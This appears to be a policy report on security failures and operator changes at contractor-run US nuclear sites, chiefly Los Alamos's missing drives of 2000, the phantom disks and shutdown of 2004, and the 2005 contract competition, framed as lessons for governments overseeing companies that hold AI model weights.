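# Security failures and changes of operator at contractor-run US nuclear sites, and what they imply for AI model weights

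## Who owns, runs and guards US nuclear weapons sites

The United States government owns the laboratories and factories that design, build and maintain its nuclear weapons, and it pays companies and universities to run them. If secrets go missing from a site or intruders get in, the government can hire a different operator, which it cannot do with its own agencies. It did so at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that developed the first atomic bombs, after a series of security failures between 2000 and 2004, and again after later failures there. After protesters broke into the Y-12 uranium plant in Tennessee in 2012, it also rearranged the contracts there.

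The record is also relevant to artificial intelligence. A few companies hold the weights of the most capable AI models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A government that stopped trusting a company to protect its weights would have to decide whether to put someone else in charge or prescribe the protections itself.

### The management and operating contract

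The Department of Energy is responsible for the weapons sites. Within it, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency, signs a management and operating contract for each site. The government keeps ownership of the land, the buildings, the plutonium and uranium, and the secrets. The contract holder, known as the operator, hires and manages the staff. Under the NNSA's *Management and Operating Contract for the Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), staff "shall be and remain employees of the Contractor", so a physicist who designs warheads there is not a civil servant. The armed guards, known as the protective force, are not civil servants either. Some work for the operator and others for a separate guard company, as at Y-12 before the break-in.

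The government reimburses the operator's allowable costs and pays a fee on top. Agencies use these cost-reimbursement contracts when they cannot define the work, or estimate its cost, well enough to agree a fixed price. According to *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, operators draw money directly from federal accounts without sending invoices, and officials are meant to review the spending once a year.

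Most of the money an operator handles is therefore not profit that it can gain or lose. For fiscal 2007, NNSA put the cost of its work at Los Alamos at $1.83 billion, including a fee of at most $73.3 million, or 4 percent. Of that fee, 30 percent was fixed, and the other 70 percent, about $51 million, was an award fee that depended on NNSA's yearly rating of the operator's performance.

NNSA decides what work the operator must do and which requirements apply, and the operator decides how to do it. Under this arrangement, contractor staff outnumber federal employees by about 33 to one. In fiscal 2022, GAO counted about 59,000 contractor staff across NNSA's eight sites and about 1,800 federal employees. NNSA committed about $18 billion to the operating contracts in fiscal 2023.

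### Los Alamos and Y-12

Los Alamos is one of two laboratories that design the nuclear explosives in American warheads, and it also makes plutonium pits, the cores of those explosives. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *About the Lab*, the laboratory covers almost 40 square miles and has 13 nuclear facilities and about 14,150 workers, including 330 guards. Its budget for fiscal 2025 was $5.28 billion, according to its *Laboratory economic impact FY 2025* (2026). GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) has the best public inventory of what needs guarding there: plutonium in the most strictly protected category, about 60,000 classified weapon and research parts, millions of classified documents, and more than 4,300 pieces of classified removable media, such as disks and drives.

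The Y-12 factory in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, is the country's only source of enriched-uranium weapon components, and it also stores enriched uranium and supplies it to the Navy, according to the Department of Energy's *Y-12 National Security Complex*. About 7,600 people worked there on the weapons programme in fiscal 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2024). The high-security zone, which workers without a top-level clearance can enter only under escort, traditionally covered 150 acres. Exchange Monitor's *DOE branches lay groundwork for future Y-12 work, NNSA exec says* reports that the department has recently shrunk it.

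### The overseers

Several bodies oversee an operator, but few can give it orders. The Secretary of Energy heads the department and is politically accountable for it. NNSA's headquarters directs the weapons programmes and decides on fees and contract years. Its site offices (now called field offices) are mostly next to the facilities they supervise, and they oversee safety, security and the contract day to day. Under the 2005 Los Alamos contract, only a contracting officer or that officer's named representative could give the operator instructions. The operator had to give other federal staff access to observe, but they could not assign work.

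The department also has its own inspectors, now called the Office of Enterprise Assessments and formerly the Office of Independent Oversight, who test security at the sites independently of the officials who manage them. The department's Inspector General audits and investigates, and GAO, which is outside the department, reports to Congress. All three can embarrass an operator or NNSA, but their findings change what happens at a site only when somebody with authority over the contract acts on them. Federal overseers may also rely on the contractor assurance system, through which the operator checks and reports on itself.

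### What the government can do to a failing operator

The table lists the measures the government can take, from mildest to most severe. The fee amounts come from the 2005 Los Alamos contract, and the fine amounts from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedural Rules for the Assessment of Civil Penalties for Classified Information Security* (10 CFR part 824).

| Lever | What the government does | What it costs the operator |
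|---|---|---|
| Directives | Orders specific work or, if the operator has not met requirements, dictates the method; can stop work for 90 days | Freedom to manage; no automatic loss of money |
| Withheld fee | Gives a poor yearly rating and pays less award fee | Up to about $51 million for fiscal 2007, with no second chance to earn it |
| Civil penalties and compliance orders | Fines the operator for breaking rules on classified information, or orders it to correct a danger to such information | Up to $187,668 per violation in 2026, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately |
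| Refusal of further contract years | Declines to grant award term, the extra years that good ratings earn, or takes back up to four years already earned | Roughly $53 million in possible fee for each year, at the budget of the time |
| Recompetition | Puts the contract out to bid | The cost of bidding and, if it loses, all later fee |
| Termination | Ends the contract before its term is up | The remaining fee, and a damaged reputation in later bids |

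Directives are the only tool that acts on the security problem itself, though they look weak; the others work through the operator's incentives. A stop-work order delays the work and can also cost the government a good deal of money, because the contracting officer may have to raise the operator's cost estimate or fee to make up for the interruption.

The fines are small compared with the contractor's fee. Congress set the maximum fine at $100,000 in October 1999, and it would have taken more than 500 fines of that size to equal the award fee available at Los Alamos for fiscal 2007. The Department of Energy's *Procedural Rules for the Assessment of Civil Penalties for Classified Information Security* (2005) limits fines under part 824 to breaches of requirements for protecting classified information, so a hole in the fence around a uranium store does not bring such a fine unless it also breaks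 one of those requirements. The department cannot fine individual employees, and its fines on certain entities named in the Atomic Energy Act cannot exceed their fees for that year.

The Secretary can also issue a compliance order when an operator has endangered classified information without breaking any listed rule, and an operator that disobeys the order can be fined. For NNSA's contractors, the NNSA Administrator signs the notices of violation after considering the enforcement director's recommendation, so the agency that decides whether to punish an operator also depends on it to deliver warheads. Part 824 may not remain in force. In May 2026 the department issued a rule that would have made it expire after a year. The department withdrew the rule in July after objections, but an identical proposal remained pending, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based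 Regulating* (2026).

Losing contract years costs an operator more than fines do. The 2005 contract had a basic term ending in September 2013, which good ratings could extend to September 2026. If the operator failed four times to earn an extra year, it could no longer earn any. Recompetition and termination are harsher still, because NNSA required the operator to be a separate company set up solely for this contract. Such a company has no other business, although its parent organisations do, and they may bid again in a new partnership.

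An operator's fear of recompetition depends on whether another company could replace it. GAO found in 2016 that the department put these contracts out to bid less often than other federal contracts because they ran longer, and officials told GAO that few companies could do the work. NNSA has since extended some contracts without competition, in some cases because it lacked the staff to hold a new competition on time.

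### Material and information

An operator guards two kinds of thing, which can be lost in different ways. The first is physical stock, namely plutonium and enriched uranium. A thief has to reach the material and carry it out, which leaves less behind, so a careful inventory should eventually reveal the loss. The operator can also concentrate guards, fences and sensors on a few places. In 2008, for example, Los Alamos stored and processed its most strictly protected category of nuclear material in a single facility. Inventories can still be wrong, however. GAO reported that inspectors had recently criticised the laboratory for unreliable accounting when material moved within a facility.

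Someone can copy information without removing any document or disk, so the owner may never find out. Information is also spread much more widely than plutonium, because designers need it at their desks. At the time of GAO's review, Los Alamos kept its secrets and classified parts in 111 vault-type rooms, and one of its five computer networks carried classified data. *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (Baker and Hamilton 2000), a review that two former members of Congress wrote for the president, singled out the danger of packing large amounts of weapons data onto small, easily hidden drives.

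One response is to number and count the drives, as though they were plutonium. Counting can reveal that a drive is missing, but not that someone has copied its contents onto an unnumbered one. Nor does an empty slot in a safe show whether anyone has read or copied the missing drive. A lost drive may therefore mean a catastrophe or a clerical error, and investigators can have trouble telling which.

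NNSA's budget roughly separates physical security from cybersecurity. For fiscal 2026 the agency received $1.25 billion for Defense Nuclear Security, which pays for guards and physical protection, and $688 million for information technology and cybersecurity combined, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). For fiscal 2027 it requested 5 percent more for Defense Nuclear Security and 36 percent more for information technology and cybersecurity.

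### The position in 1999

The University of California had run Los Alamos since the laboratory's founding. In March 1999 it dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a scientist who worked on the computer codes that simulate nuclear explosions. Investigators had suspected him of spying for China. They then found that he had copied classified information from classified computers onto unmarked storage media and taken the media out of authorised work areas. An inventory would not have revealed this, because nothing was missing. Prosecutors never charged him with passing secrets to another country, and in 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defence information.

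A congressional committee had accused China of stealing design information on American warheads. The same month, President Clinton asked his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, led by the former senator Warren Rudman, to examine security at the weapons laboratories. Rudman's panel reported in June, after 90 days, that for two decades the department had "embodied science at its best and security of secrets at its worst" (American Institute of Physics, *Science and Security at the Weapons Labs*, 1999). Critics of the department have quoted that sentence ever since.

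The panel analysed about 115 investigations and reports from 1979 to 1999, by Baker and Hamilton's later count. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999) found that these reviews had repeatedly identified the same flaws, and that officials had learned to defeat reform by waiting for its sponsors to leave. The department had gone through nine secretaries in 22 years. A task force under one of them, James Watkins, made recommendations in 1990, but almost none survived the arrival of a new administration. A deputy secretary, Charles Curtis, drew up another list in late 1996, and his successors dropped it.

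The panel generally thought well of physical security at the laboratories, which it said had some of the most advanced protective technology in the world. But it found persistent weaknesses in personnel checks, information security and counterintelligence. It thought the evidence made espionage a plausible inference but did not prove it, and that the actual damage might be unknowable. It also complained that politicians had presented possible damage as probable disaster.

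The panel faulted the laboratories for arrogance about security, but it criticized the government at least as harshly. It described layers of federal officials who all claimed responsibility while none had enough of it to make a difference, and field offices that acted as a shadow headquarters. If the panel was right, replacing a laboratory's operator would leave the same confused federal oversight in place.

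Congress first reorganised the overseers. Partly because of concern about security, a defence act of October 1999 created NNSA as a separate agency inside the department and limited other departmental officials' authority over it. The same act introduced the fines for violations involving classified information, though the department did not finish the procedure for imposing them until January 2005. NNSA began operating in 2000, and the operator at Los Alamos kept its contract, which ran until September 2002.

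## The missing drives and disks at Los Alamos, 2000 to 2004

On 7 May 2000, before the Senate had confirmed NNSA's first head, staff at Los Alamos discovered that two hard drives containing nuclear weapon data were missing. The drives turned up behind a photocopier 40 days later. In July 2004 the laboratory reported two classified disks missing and stopped most of its work, but investigators eventually concluded that the disks had never existed. Unlike the 2000 incident, in which staff lost control of real secrets, the 2004 loss was an error in the laboratory's inventory, which was so unreliable that nobody could tell this at first.

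### The vault in X Division

The hard drives belonged to the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, specialists from the weapons laboratories who are on call around the clock to find and disable nuclear devices. Team members carried the drives, each about the size of a deck of cards, into the field for use in laptops. The drives held diagrams and other details of American, French, Russian and Chinese weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier*. Baker and Hamilton, who reviewed the incident for the president, judged that the data could help a hostile group or state design a nuclear weapon.

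The team kept the drives in a vault in X Division, which designs weapons, and an outsider would have had trouble getting there. About 8,000 people had badges for the building, and about 1,300 of them could enter the division's restricted area, according to the *Prepared Statement of Dr. John C. Browne* (2000), the laboratory director's testimony to a House subcommittee. Twenty-six people could enter the vault alone, and another 57 could enter if escorted by one of the 26, according to Browne's earlier testimony to senators, *Security Issues at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2000).

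The controls on those insiders were weak. According to the House Commerce Committee's *Weaknesses in Classified Information Security Controls at DOE's Nuclear Weapon Laboratories* (2000), the record of a hearing that July, about half of the 26, including the vault's custodian, were not on the emergency team and had no need to know what was on the drives. The laboratory had not changed the combination since 1996, although the access list had changed, so people whose work in the vault had ended could still have opened the door. The team also shared the vault with another programme.

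During working hours, nobody recorded who entered the vault or what they took out. Browne told senators that neither the department nor the laboratory required a log of entries. Staff had to record removing a drive only if they were taking it out of the vault, the restricted area and the wider security area. A GAO witness told the House Commerce Committee that its auditors had searched hundreds of pages of orders and manuals and found no rule requiring a sign-out sheet. There had been no such rule even in 1988, when the department's controls on documents were much stricter.

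In 1988 the department required its sites to number every Secret document, take an inventory every three years, issue receipts when a document changed hands inside a site, and get the originator's approval before copying it. It dropped all these requirements in 1992, as part of a government-wide effort to set one standard for government and industry. By 1998 it had also dropped most of the equivalent rules for Top Secret documents. Browne thought the change had made it easier to lose track of who owned a document. He estimated that relisting all the laboratory's roughly six million classified items would cost at least $60 million, and that keeping the list up to date would cost about $25 million a year.

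The rules also required a collection of documents to have only the protection due to its most sensitive item, so a drive holding many Secret documents needed no more protection than one Secret page. Federal inspectors had missed these weaknesses. They had covered vault operations at Los Alamos in 19 inspections since 1994 and made two findings, neither about access or sign-out. At the end of 1999 the department's independent inspectors gave the laboratory's security their highest rating.

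### Twenty-five days without a report

As a wildfire approached the laboratory on the evening of 7 May, two members of the emergency team got permission to enter the vault and move their kit somewhere safer. They found the locked bag for the drives empty. They filled it with drives from another kit, moved their kit to a different vault and told no senior manager, according to Route Fifty's *Disk drives found, but Los Alamos questions linger* (2000) and Browne. The fire then closed the laboratory until 22 May, when at least one team member went back into the vault and again nobody told senior managers.

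The division's managers learned of the loss on 31 May. Browne learned of it on the afternoon of 1 June, and the laboratory faxed the department at 5:07 p.m. Baker and Hamilton found that under the rules staff should have told the associate director for nuclear weapons and the head of security within eight hours of noticing the loss.

Some employees argued that the report was on time because the drives did not count as missing until 30 May, when staff established that nobody had sent them to another laboratory for an exercise. The laboratory's managers rejected this argument. Their position is supported by the department's manual, which required anyone who knew of a loss or possible compromise to report it immediately. Baker and Hamilton thought that employees who saw nothing wrong with a three-week delay either did not understand the rules or did not respect them.

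The delay mattered because investigators can sometimes reconstruct an item's movements if they start at once. The last formal check on the drives was in early January. Somebody had apparently seen them on 7 April and perhaps on 27 April, but Browne had little confidence in either sighting. The drives had been missing for at least 40 days, and possibly for five months.

Security staff interviewed 85 people, many of them more than once, and searched safes, vaults and offices before the FBI joined the inquiry. On 16 June a laboratory employee found both drives behind a photocopier in X Division, outside the vault. Searchers had already checked the room more than once. An official told the Los Angeles Times that whoever had the drives was probably afraid to come forward and had dropped them there. Eugene Habiger, the department's security chief, blamed human error, not espionage. Senator Richard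 Shelby, who chaired the intelligence committee, argued that the government had to presume the data was compromised once the drives had left its control.

Baker and Hamilton admitted that they did not know how or why the drives had gone missing, whether the drives had been behind the copier the whole time, or what had happened to them while they were missing. Recovering the drives did not show whether anyone had copied them. Nobody showed that a spy had been involved, but the laboratory had lost control of sensitive weapon data and could not say for how long.

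### What Baker and Hamilton concluded

Energy Secretary Bill Richardson asked for the review on 13 June, and Baker and Hamilton reported in September. They visited Los Alamos and interviewed dozens of people, but avoided anyone who might have been involved so that they would not interfere with the criminal investigation. Their report is therefore better evidence about conditions at the laboratory than about the cause of this loss.

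They considered the department's rules for classified information generally rigorous and thorough, but so numerous that they might be needlessly confusing. Rules changed often, sometimes within a single part of the laboratory, and managers seldom consulted the people who had to follow them. Some staff could not run programs they needed because the programs took longer than the time between bathroom breaks.

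Baker and Hamilton found no evidence that a gap in the rules had caused the loss. In their view, anyone who took the drives out of the vault without accounting for them had clearly broken the rules. Richardson likewise told senators in his *Prepared Statement of Secretary of Energy Bill Richardson* (2000) that staff had not followed the department's procedures. But Representative Fred Upton, who chaired the July hearing, said the department had set its minimum requirements so low that almost any practice could count as compliance. Upton had the better argument about the vault, because staff were required to keep control of the drives but not to record taking them out, so nobody could check who had failed to keep control of them.

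The two reviewers were most critical of the confusion over who was responsible for security. They asked the people involved and got incompatible answers:

| Who | Whom they thought responsible for the team's security |
|---|---|
| Some department officials who oversaw the team | The laboratory's management |
| NNSA's acting deputy administrator for defence programmes | His own office |
| The laboratory's management | Essentially the department, particularly after it appointed a "security czar" |
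| The laboratory's security staff | Unclear: they thought the team was special and exempt from their normal oversight |
| University of California officials | They had apparently not focused on the question, although their contract made the university responsible |

A former chair of the university's advisory committee on the laboratories, a scientist with decades of experience in intelligence and nuclear weapons, told Baker and Hamilton that he had not known the university had this duty. The government had written the duty into the contract and tied part of the fee to performance, yet senior people on the operator's side did not know about it. On 16 June, the day the drives turned up, NNSA's deputy administrator wrote to Browne that the laboratory was responsible for the security of all its programmes unless told otherwise.

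Richardson had created the post of security czar, held by Habiger, to try to fix this. Baker and Hamilton concluded that the post could not work because its holder was responsible for security but had no line authority over the people handling the secrets. They wanted authority to run from the NNSA Administrator through line managers to each employee. They also recommended that the university's managers keep responsibility for security as long as the university ran Los Alamos.

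Upton wanted federal security experts to take over security at the laboratories and leave the science to the scientists. Representative John Dingell and five other Democrats asked Richardson to end the university's contract. The department chose a milder course, saying on 30 June that it would explore ways to bring outside security expertise into the university and the laboratory.

#### Fear and "zero tolerance"

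Richardson had announced a "zero tolerance" policy on security violations after the Wen Ho Lee affair in 1999. When Baker and Hamilton visited in August 2000, the staff were frightened. FBI agents had put up crime-scene tape in the offices, prosecutors were questioning employees before a grand jury, and some employees had taken out second mortgages to pay their lawyers. One employee told the reviewers that the department's Albuquerque office had encouraged people to report violations a few years earlier and then, when the numbers rose, "started coming after us". Another had stopped talking to security staff but admitted this was "not the best way to keep security in this place".

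Baker and Hamilton advised the department to abandon zero tolerance so that employees could report mistakes without fearing undue punishment. They still wanted prosecutors to pursue real crimes, but they thought employees who faced prison for errors would hide them, and inspectors would learn less about the laboratory's weaknesses.

This argument is plausible, but the hard-drive incident does not prove it. The reviewers had not spoken to the people who kept quiet in May, the employees they met had reasons to resent punishment, and the fire accounts for part of the delay. Browne gave some support to the general point. The laboratory recorded about 40 security incidents a year, most minor and reported by the staff responsible, and he said he would be suspicious if the number were very low. But he had also set a goal of zero violations, and had fired three people and suspended four for serious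 ones.

Browne also put six managers on paid leave while the university reviewed the incident, but the department and the FBI soon told the university to suspend its review. The journalist William Broad later reported that the university had proposed to discipline several managers and supervisors throughout the chain of command.

#### The technical remedies

Baker and Hamilton recommended that the laboratory consider encrypting classified drives. Encryption is an engineered control, a safeguard built into the equipment. It protects a lost drive even if every rule about vaults has failed, but it does not stop an insider who holds the key. They also recommended bar codes on disks and documents, sign-out procedures, vaults that the emergency team did not share with other programmes, and access only for people with a clear need to know. They wanted the government to classify a collection of secrets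 according to its combined sensitivity, and suggested that teams in the field might receive data over secure links so that they would not need to carry drives.

Richardson had ordered some of these measures on 19 June, including vault logs and encryption of certain media. At Los Alamos, Browne brought in logs at all 96 vaults and cut the access list for X Division's restricted area from about 1,300 people to 600. He also had staff put bar codes on some 65,000 portable storage devices holding secret weapon data, which they had almost finished by July. Representative Bart Stupak complained to the House Commerce Committee that the bar codes would identify each item but not who had it, while the public library in his home town of Menominee, Michigan, could do both. Browne conceded that tighter controls might not have prevented the incident, but said they would have made it easier to detect someone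 breaking the rules.

### More missing media in 2003 and 2004

A bar-coded inventory helps only if its entries match the disks in the safes. By late 2003 Los Alamos had more than 80,000 pieces of classified removable media to track, according to GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005). After reports of missing pieces that year, the laboratory took an inventory and cut the total to about 35,000 by moving information onto secure networks and destroying the disks.

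In March 2004 the laboratory determined that somebody had destroyed a classified disk without the required paperwork, leaving no proper record of what had happened to it. Staff reported this incident correctly. A laboratory spokesman told Physics Today that managers reacted much more strongly to the next lapse because they had regarded the earlier ones as unintentional (*Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach*, 2004).

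On 7 July 2004 the laboratory reported that two classified disks were missing, but the disks had never existed. The Energy Department's review found that staff had recorded bar codes for them in the inventory, and a separate FBI investigation supported that finding, according to CBS News' *'Missing' Nuke Disks Never Existed*.

A proper count would have exposed the mistake, because the person counting would have found no disks. Instead, GAO reported, employees falsified the records to cover up the error. The laboratory's director, Peter Nanos, told Congress that somebody had signed an inventory sheet although nobody had taken an inventory, according to the Associated Press' *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*. The sheet appeared to confirm that the disks had been in their place, so when nobody could find them later, two unused bar codes looked like a theft. The laboratory said that it might have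 solved the mystery quickly if not for the false sheet.

By mid-August there were press reports that the disks had never existed, and NNSA announced in January 2005 that several investigations had confirmed this. Senator Pete Domenici compared the affair to a false positive in a medical test. The comparison is fair, but the falsified sheet suggests that an inventory could also miss a real theft, which would be worse. If employees will sign for disks they have not looked at, they may also sign for one that somebody has stolen.

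### The shutdown

A week after the disks were reported missing, a laser partially blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing eye protection. Nanos suspended nearly all the laboratory's work on 16 July, citing a pattern of safety and security incidents. GAO found that the laboratory recorded 98 reportable safety, security and environmental incidents in the year to June 2004, compared with 81 in fiscal 2002. Laboratory officials said that in both July cases employees had ignored procedures and then tried to cover up what had happened.

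According to Physics Today, Nanos warned his staff that if one of the "cowboys" who thought the rules did not apply to them did something stupid, "you can just kiss the University of California goodbye". On 23 July the deputy energy secretary ordered every site in the department to stop work with accountable classified media until it had counted them. Almost all the sites resumed within six weeks, and the stoppage reportedly cost $13.2 million outside Los Alamos.

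At Los Alamos the shutdown lasted until 27 May 2005, just over ten months, though most employees returned to their normal work far sooner. Managers sorted the laboratory's work into 384 activities and ranked them by risk:

- All 341 low-risk activities, such as administration and unclassified computing, had permission to resume by 18 August 2004.
- All 25 moderate-risk activities had permission by mid-December.
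- The 18 most hazardous activities, which included work with nuclear materials and classified media, took longest. Fourteen of them had permission by early February 2005.

Work that the laboratory and NNSA considered critical continued throughout under special supervision. Some of it did not return to normal status until May, which is why some accounts describe a six-month shutdown.

Review teams identified 3,477 problems, 430 of which had to be fixed before work could restart. The total covers safety as well as security, and GAO did not say how many problems were of each kind, so it cannot serve as a count of security failures. The laboratory also destroyed about 15,000 more pieces of classified media and put the remaining 20,000 or so in 20 central libraries, where security specialists counted them every day. In February 2005 NNSA let the laboratory count them weekly.

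The department's Inspector General sampled 305 people who had left Los Alamos and found that 40 percent had not followed the exit procedures. The laboratory therefore had no assurance that they had handed in their badges or accounted for their classified documents, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *A Review of Ongoing Management Concerns at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005).

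Laboratory officials told GAO that employees knew the safety procedures well enough but had long considered them cumbersome and unnecessary. Baker and Hamilton had put much more weight on confusion as a cause. The falsified inventory fits the officials' explanation better, because employees did not need clearer guidance to know that they should not sign for a count that never took place.

Many scientists thought Nanos was condemning the whole staff for the acts of a few. Brad Holian, a physicist at the laboratory, argued that Los Alamos had a better record on serious accidents than any other weapons laboratory, according to Physics Today's *Missing Magazines Highlight Staff Distrust of Los Alamos Management* (2005). A colleague, David Hanson, said the director had caused much stress and distrust.

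The shutdown did not stop employees from hiding mistakes. In June 2005, within weeks of its end, two employees inhaled fumes while mixing acids. One of them went to hospital but did not tell management about the accident for seven weeks. Representative Diana DeGette, who had visited Los Alamos the previous summer, told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that she did not expect a change of management alone to solve the laboratory's problems.

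### What the shutdown cost

The laboratory put the cost of the shutdown at $121 million and NNSA at $370 million. They started from the same payroll but disagreed about what counted as stopped work. GAO illustrated the difference with an imaginary unit that spends $10,000 a day on labour, 40 percent of it on low-risk work, 50 percent on moderate-risk work and 10 percent on high-risk work:

| Stage | Daily cost by the laboratory's method | Daily cost by NNSA's method |
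|---|---|---|
| All work stopped | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Low-risk work resumed | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| Low- and moderate-risk work resumed | $1,000 | $10,000 |

NNSA counted a whole unit as idle until its last activity restarted. Its officials knew this overstated the cost, and they presented the result only as an upper limit.

GAO thought the laboratory's figure was probably too low. The laboratory had left out most support costs, which would have raised the estimate to about $155 million. It had also left out the time of the 15 people who spent four months or more reviewing restarts, and had relied on managers' guesses about how their staff divided their time. Neither estimate included the later cost of fixing the 3,047 remaining problems or making up for delays.

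Nobody could work out the true cost because the laboratory had not set up accounting codes to record time spent on the shutdown. Two weeks after work stopped, NNSA's site manager told the laboratory to track the costs, but it did not create the codes until January 2005. When NNSA asked it to correct the time records from October, the laboratory replied that this would take over 16,000 hours and cost $1.6 million, and that the corrected records would probably be no more accurate.

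The shutdown also delayed weapons work. The final design review for the refurbished W76, a Navy warhead, was three months late, and Sandia, another weapons laboratory, could not build 300 neutron generators because Los Alamos could not supply a component. Programme managers said almost all of the programmes had caught up by the end of fiscal 2005, though some did so by giving scientists less time to analyse test results.

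Nanos defended the spending as an investment in safety and security. That is reasonable for the months spent reviewing hazardous work, but the report of missing disks turned out to be a paperwork error.

### Firings and the fee cut

The laboratory suspended 23 employees in the first weeks, 19 over the disks and four over the laser accident. According to CBS News, it eventually fired four people over the two cases, and a fifth resigned. The two employees who had falsified the inventory sheet were among those fired.

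NNSA also cut the university's fee, by $5.1 million according to Physics Today and $5.8 million according to the Associated Press. The announcement by NNSA (2005) explains both figures. For fiscal 2004 the university could earn up to $8.7 million: a fixed fee of $3.5 million and up to $5.2 million for performance. NNSA rated the laboratory's operations unsatisfactory, which cost the university $2.1 million. Linton Brooks, the NNSA Administrator, considered that too lenient and took away just over $3 million more.

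The penalties therefore came to about $5.1 million. The university received $2.9 million, $5.8 million less than the maximum. NNSA did not itemise the other $0.7 million or so of that shortfall. The university probably lost it through the ordinary performance rating, since NNSA rated its work on scientific and other mission goals "good", one grade below the top.

NNSA called this the largest fee reduction it had ever imposed on a national laboratory, but the penalties equaled about 4 percent of the lower estimate of the shutdown's cost. The government paid nearly all of that cost. The contract allowed the laboratory to stop work for safety and security reasons, so NNSA accepted most of the spending as reimbursable. It challenged $14.3 million and was still negotiating with the university over that sum when GAO reported in November 2005.

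Several members of Congress objected, saying the university should pay for the results of its own poor management. The university also faced the more serious threat of losing Los Alamos altogether. In 2003, before the phantom disks were reported missing, the department had announced that it would put the contract out to bid because of weaknesses in the laboratory's business practices.

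## The 2005 competition for Los Alamos and the for-profit contract

On 30 April 2003, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham announced that the University of California would have to bid for Los Alamos when its contract expired in September 2005. The university had run the laboratory for 60 years and had never faced a competitor. Abraham was reacting mainly to a purchasing scandal.

### Fraud and two fired investigators

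The scandal came to light in the summer of 2002. Abraham asked his deputy, Kyle McSlarrow, and NNSA's acting head, Linton Brooks, to examine the university's relationship with the laboratory. Their report appears in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Review of the University of California's Management Contract for Los Alamos* (2003), the record of a hearing held the day after the announcement.

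Several employees had used government purchase cards fraudulently, and someone had tried to buy a car. The fraud cost the government only about $3,000, but the university's auditors found another $195,246 of purchases with missing or inadequate records. Two other employees had apparently doctored purchase orders to get more than $300,000 worth of goods for themselves. The laboratory also could not account for $1.3 million of property.

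The laboratory fired two former police officers it had hired as investigators, within days after they raised concerns with the department's Inspector General. Abraham, the university and the Inspector General called the firings "incomprehensible", though the Inspector General did not substantiate an allegation that managers had deliberately hidden crimes.

### How far security was the reason

McSlarrow and Brooks cited poor business management as the reason for opening the contract to competition. They wrote that they had no evidence that the lax approach to business had extended to science or security. Department policy presumed competition unless an operator had performed exceptionally well, and they judged that the university's business management had not met that standard. In his memorandum, printed in the Department of Energy's *DOE To Compete Los Alamos National Laboratory Management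 and Operations Contract* (2003), Abraham also blamed the university for management failures "that came to light in 2002" and did not mention Wen Ho Lee or the hard drives.

Security was also a concern, though a secondary one. McSlarrow and Brooks said that fear of the lax practices spreading was a main reason for pressing the university to act quickly. Physics Today's *LANL Contract to Open for Bid* (2003) placed the fraud allegations at the end of a string of problems that began with the Lee case. At the hearing, Representative Peter Deutsch said congressional investigators had found classified media missing without an acceptable explanation.

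One audit also casts doubt on the claim that security was unaffected. The Inspector General had found that the laboratory wrote off missing laptops without a formal inquiry and did not always report stolen ones to the right office. According to Deutsch, the Inspector General doubted that Los Alamos could ensure that classified information was protected, because some of the poorly controlled laptops contained it.

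The earlier security failures had also drawn officials' attention away from purchasing. In January 2001, two days before the Bush administration took office, the department extended the university's contract without competition. It added a list of management reforms known as Appendix O in response to the security problems. NNSA judged all the reforms complete by September 2002, but none concerned business services. McSlarrow and Brooks found that the university's supervisors had concentrated on science, security, the environment and projects, and that briefings to its governing board never covered business practices.

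Federal overseers had made the same mistake. They checked each area of performance separately and rated the laboratory's management "excellent" at almost the same time as Abraham declared a "systemic management failure". Brooks told the committee that NNSA shared responsibility.

Far more managers also lost their posts over the purchasing scandal than over the security failures. No senior manager had been dismissed, demoted or reassigned over the Lee case or the hard drives. After the purchasing scandal the director resigned, and the university fired his principal deputy and dismissed, demoted or transferred 16 other officials, including the head of the security office.

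Some critics wanted faster action. The Project On Government Oversight's *POGO Letter to Energy Secretary Abraham recommending immediate competition of management contract* (2003) warned that more revelations were coming. McSlarrow and Brooks opposed immediate termination because it would disrupt the science and the university's reforms. They also thought that other operators would have no reason to correct their failures if a vigorous effort to do so led only to dismissal. By 8 April, 266 employees had applied to retire, compared with 177 retirements in all of 2002, and the two officials suspected that talk of termination was partly responsible.

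They also advised Abraham against hiring one contractor for science and another for business. They thought having the director report to two organisations would worsen the existing split between scientists and administrators. Instead, they suggested that the university bid with a partner experienced in business and project management.

### Congress widens the policy

Congress soon made it difficult for the department to change its mind. *108th Congress Public Law 137*, a spending act of December 2003, dealt with the contracts for Los Alamos, Livermore, Lawrence Berkeley, Argonne and Ames, which the government had awarded without competition more than 50 years earlier. The department could not keep paying for any of these contracts unless the Secretary announced within 60 days that he would either open it to competition or let it lapse. The act allowed extensions of up to two years to allow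 time for a competition.

Abraham had announced the Los Alamos competition seven months before the act, which extended the policy to laboratories that had not had the same scandal. On 30 January 2004 he added five more laboratory contracts to those up for competition, according to the Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter 2004-02* (2004). He believed that competition generally made laboratories run better.

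### What the bids had to show

A board of career civil servants began work on the competition in May 2004. Its chairman was Tyler Przybylek, formerly NNSA's general counsel. In December NNSA published a draft request for proposals, with eight criteria worth 1,000 points in total:

| Criterion in the draft | Points |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | 325 |
| Laboratory operations | 175 |
| Key personnel | 150 |
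| Past performance | 75 |
| Business operations | 75 |
| Three other criteria together | 200 |

The first four figures come from *Nuke Lab Contract* (2004), a commentary on Military.com, and the fifth from comments on the draft by Nuclear Watch of New Mexico, a group critical of the laboratory. Neither source lists security as a separate criterion. It probably came under laboratory operations, in which case it shared 175 points with other subjects, while science alone had 325. NNSA could still change the weights before it issued the final request.

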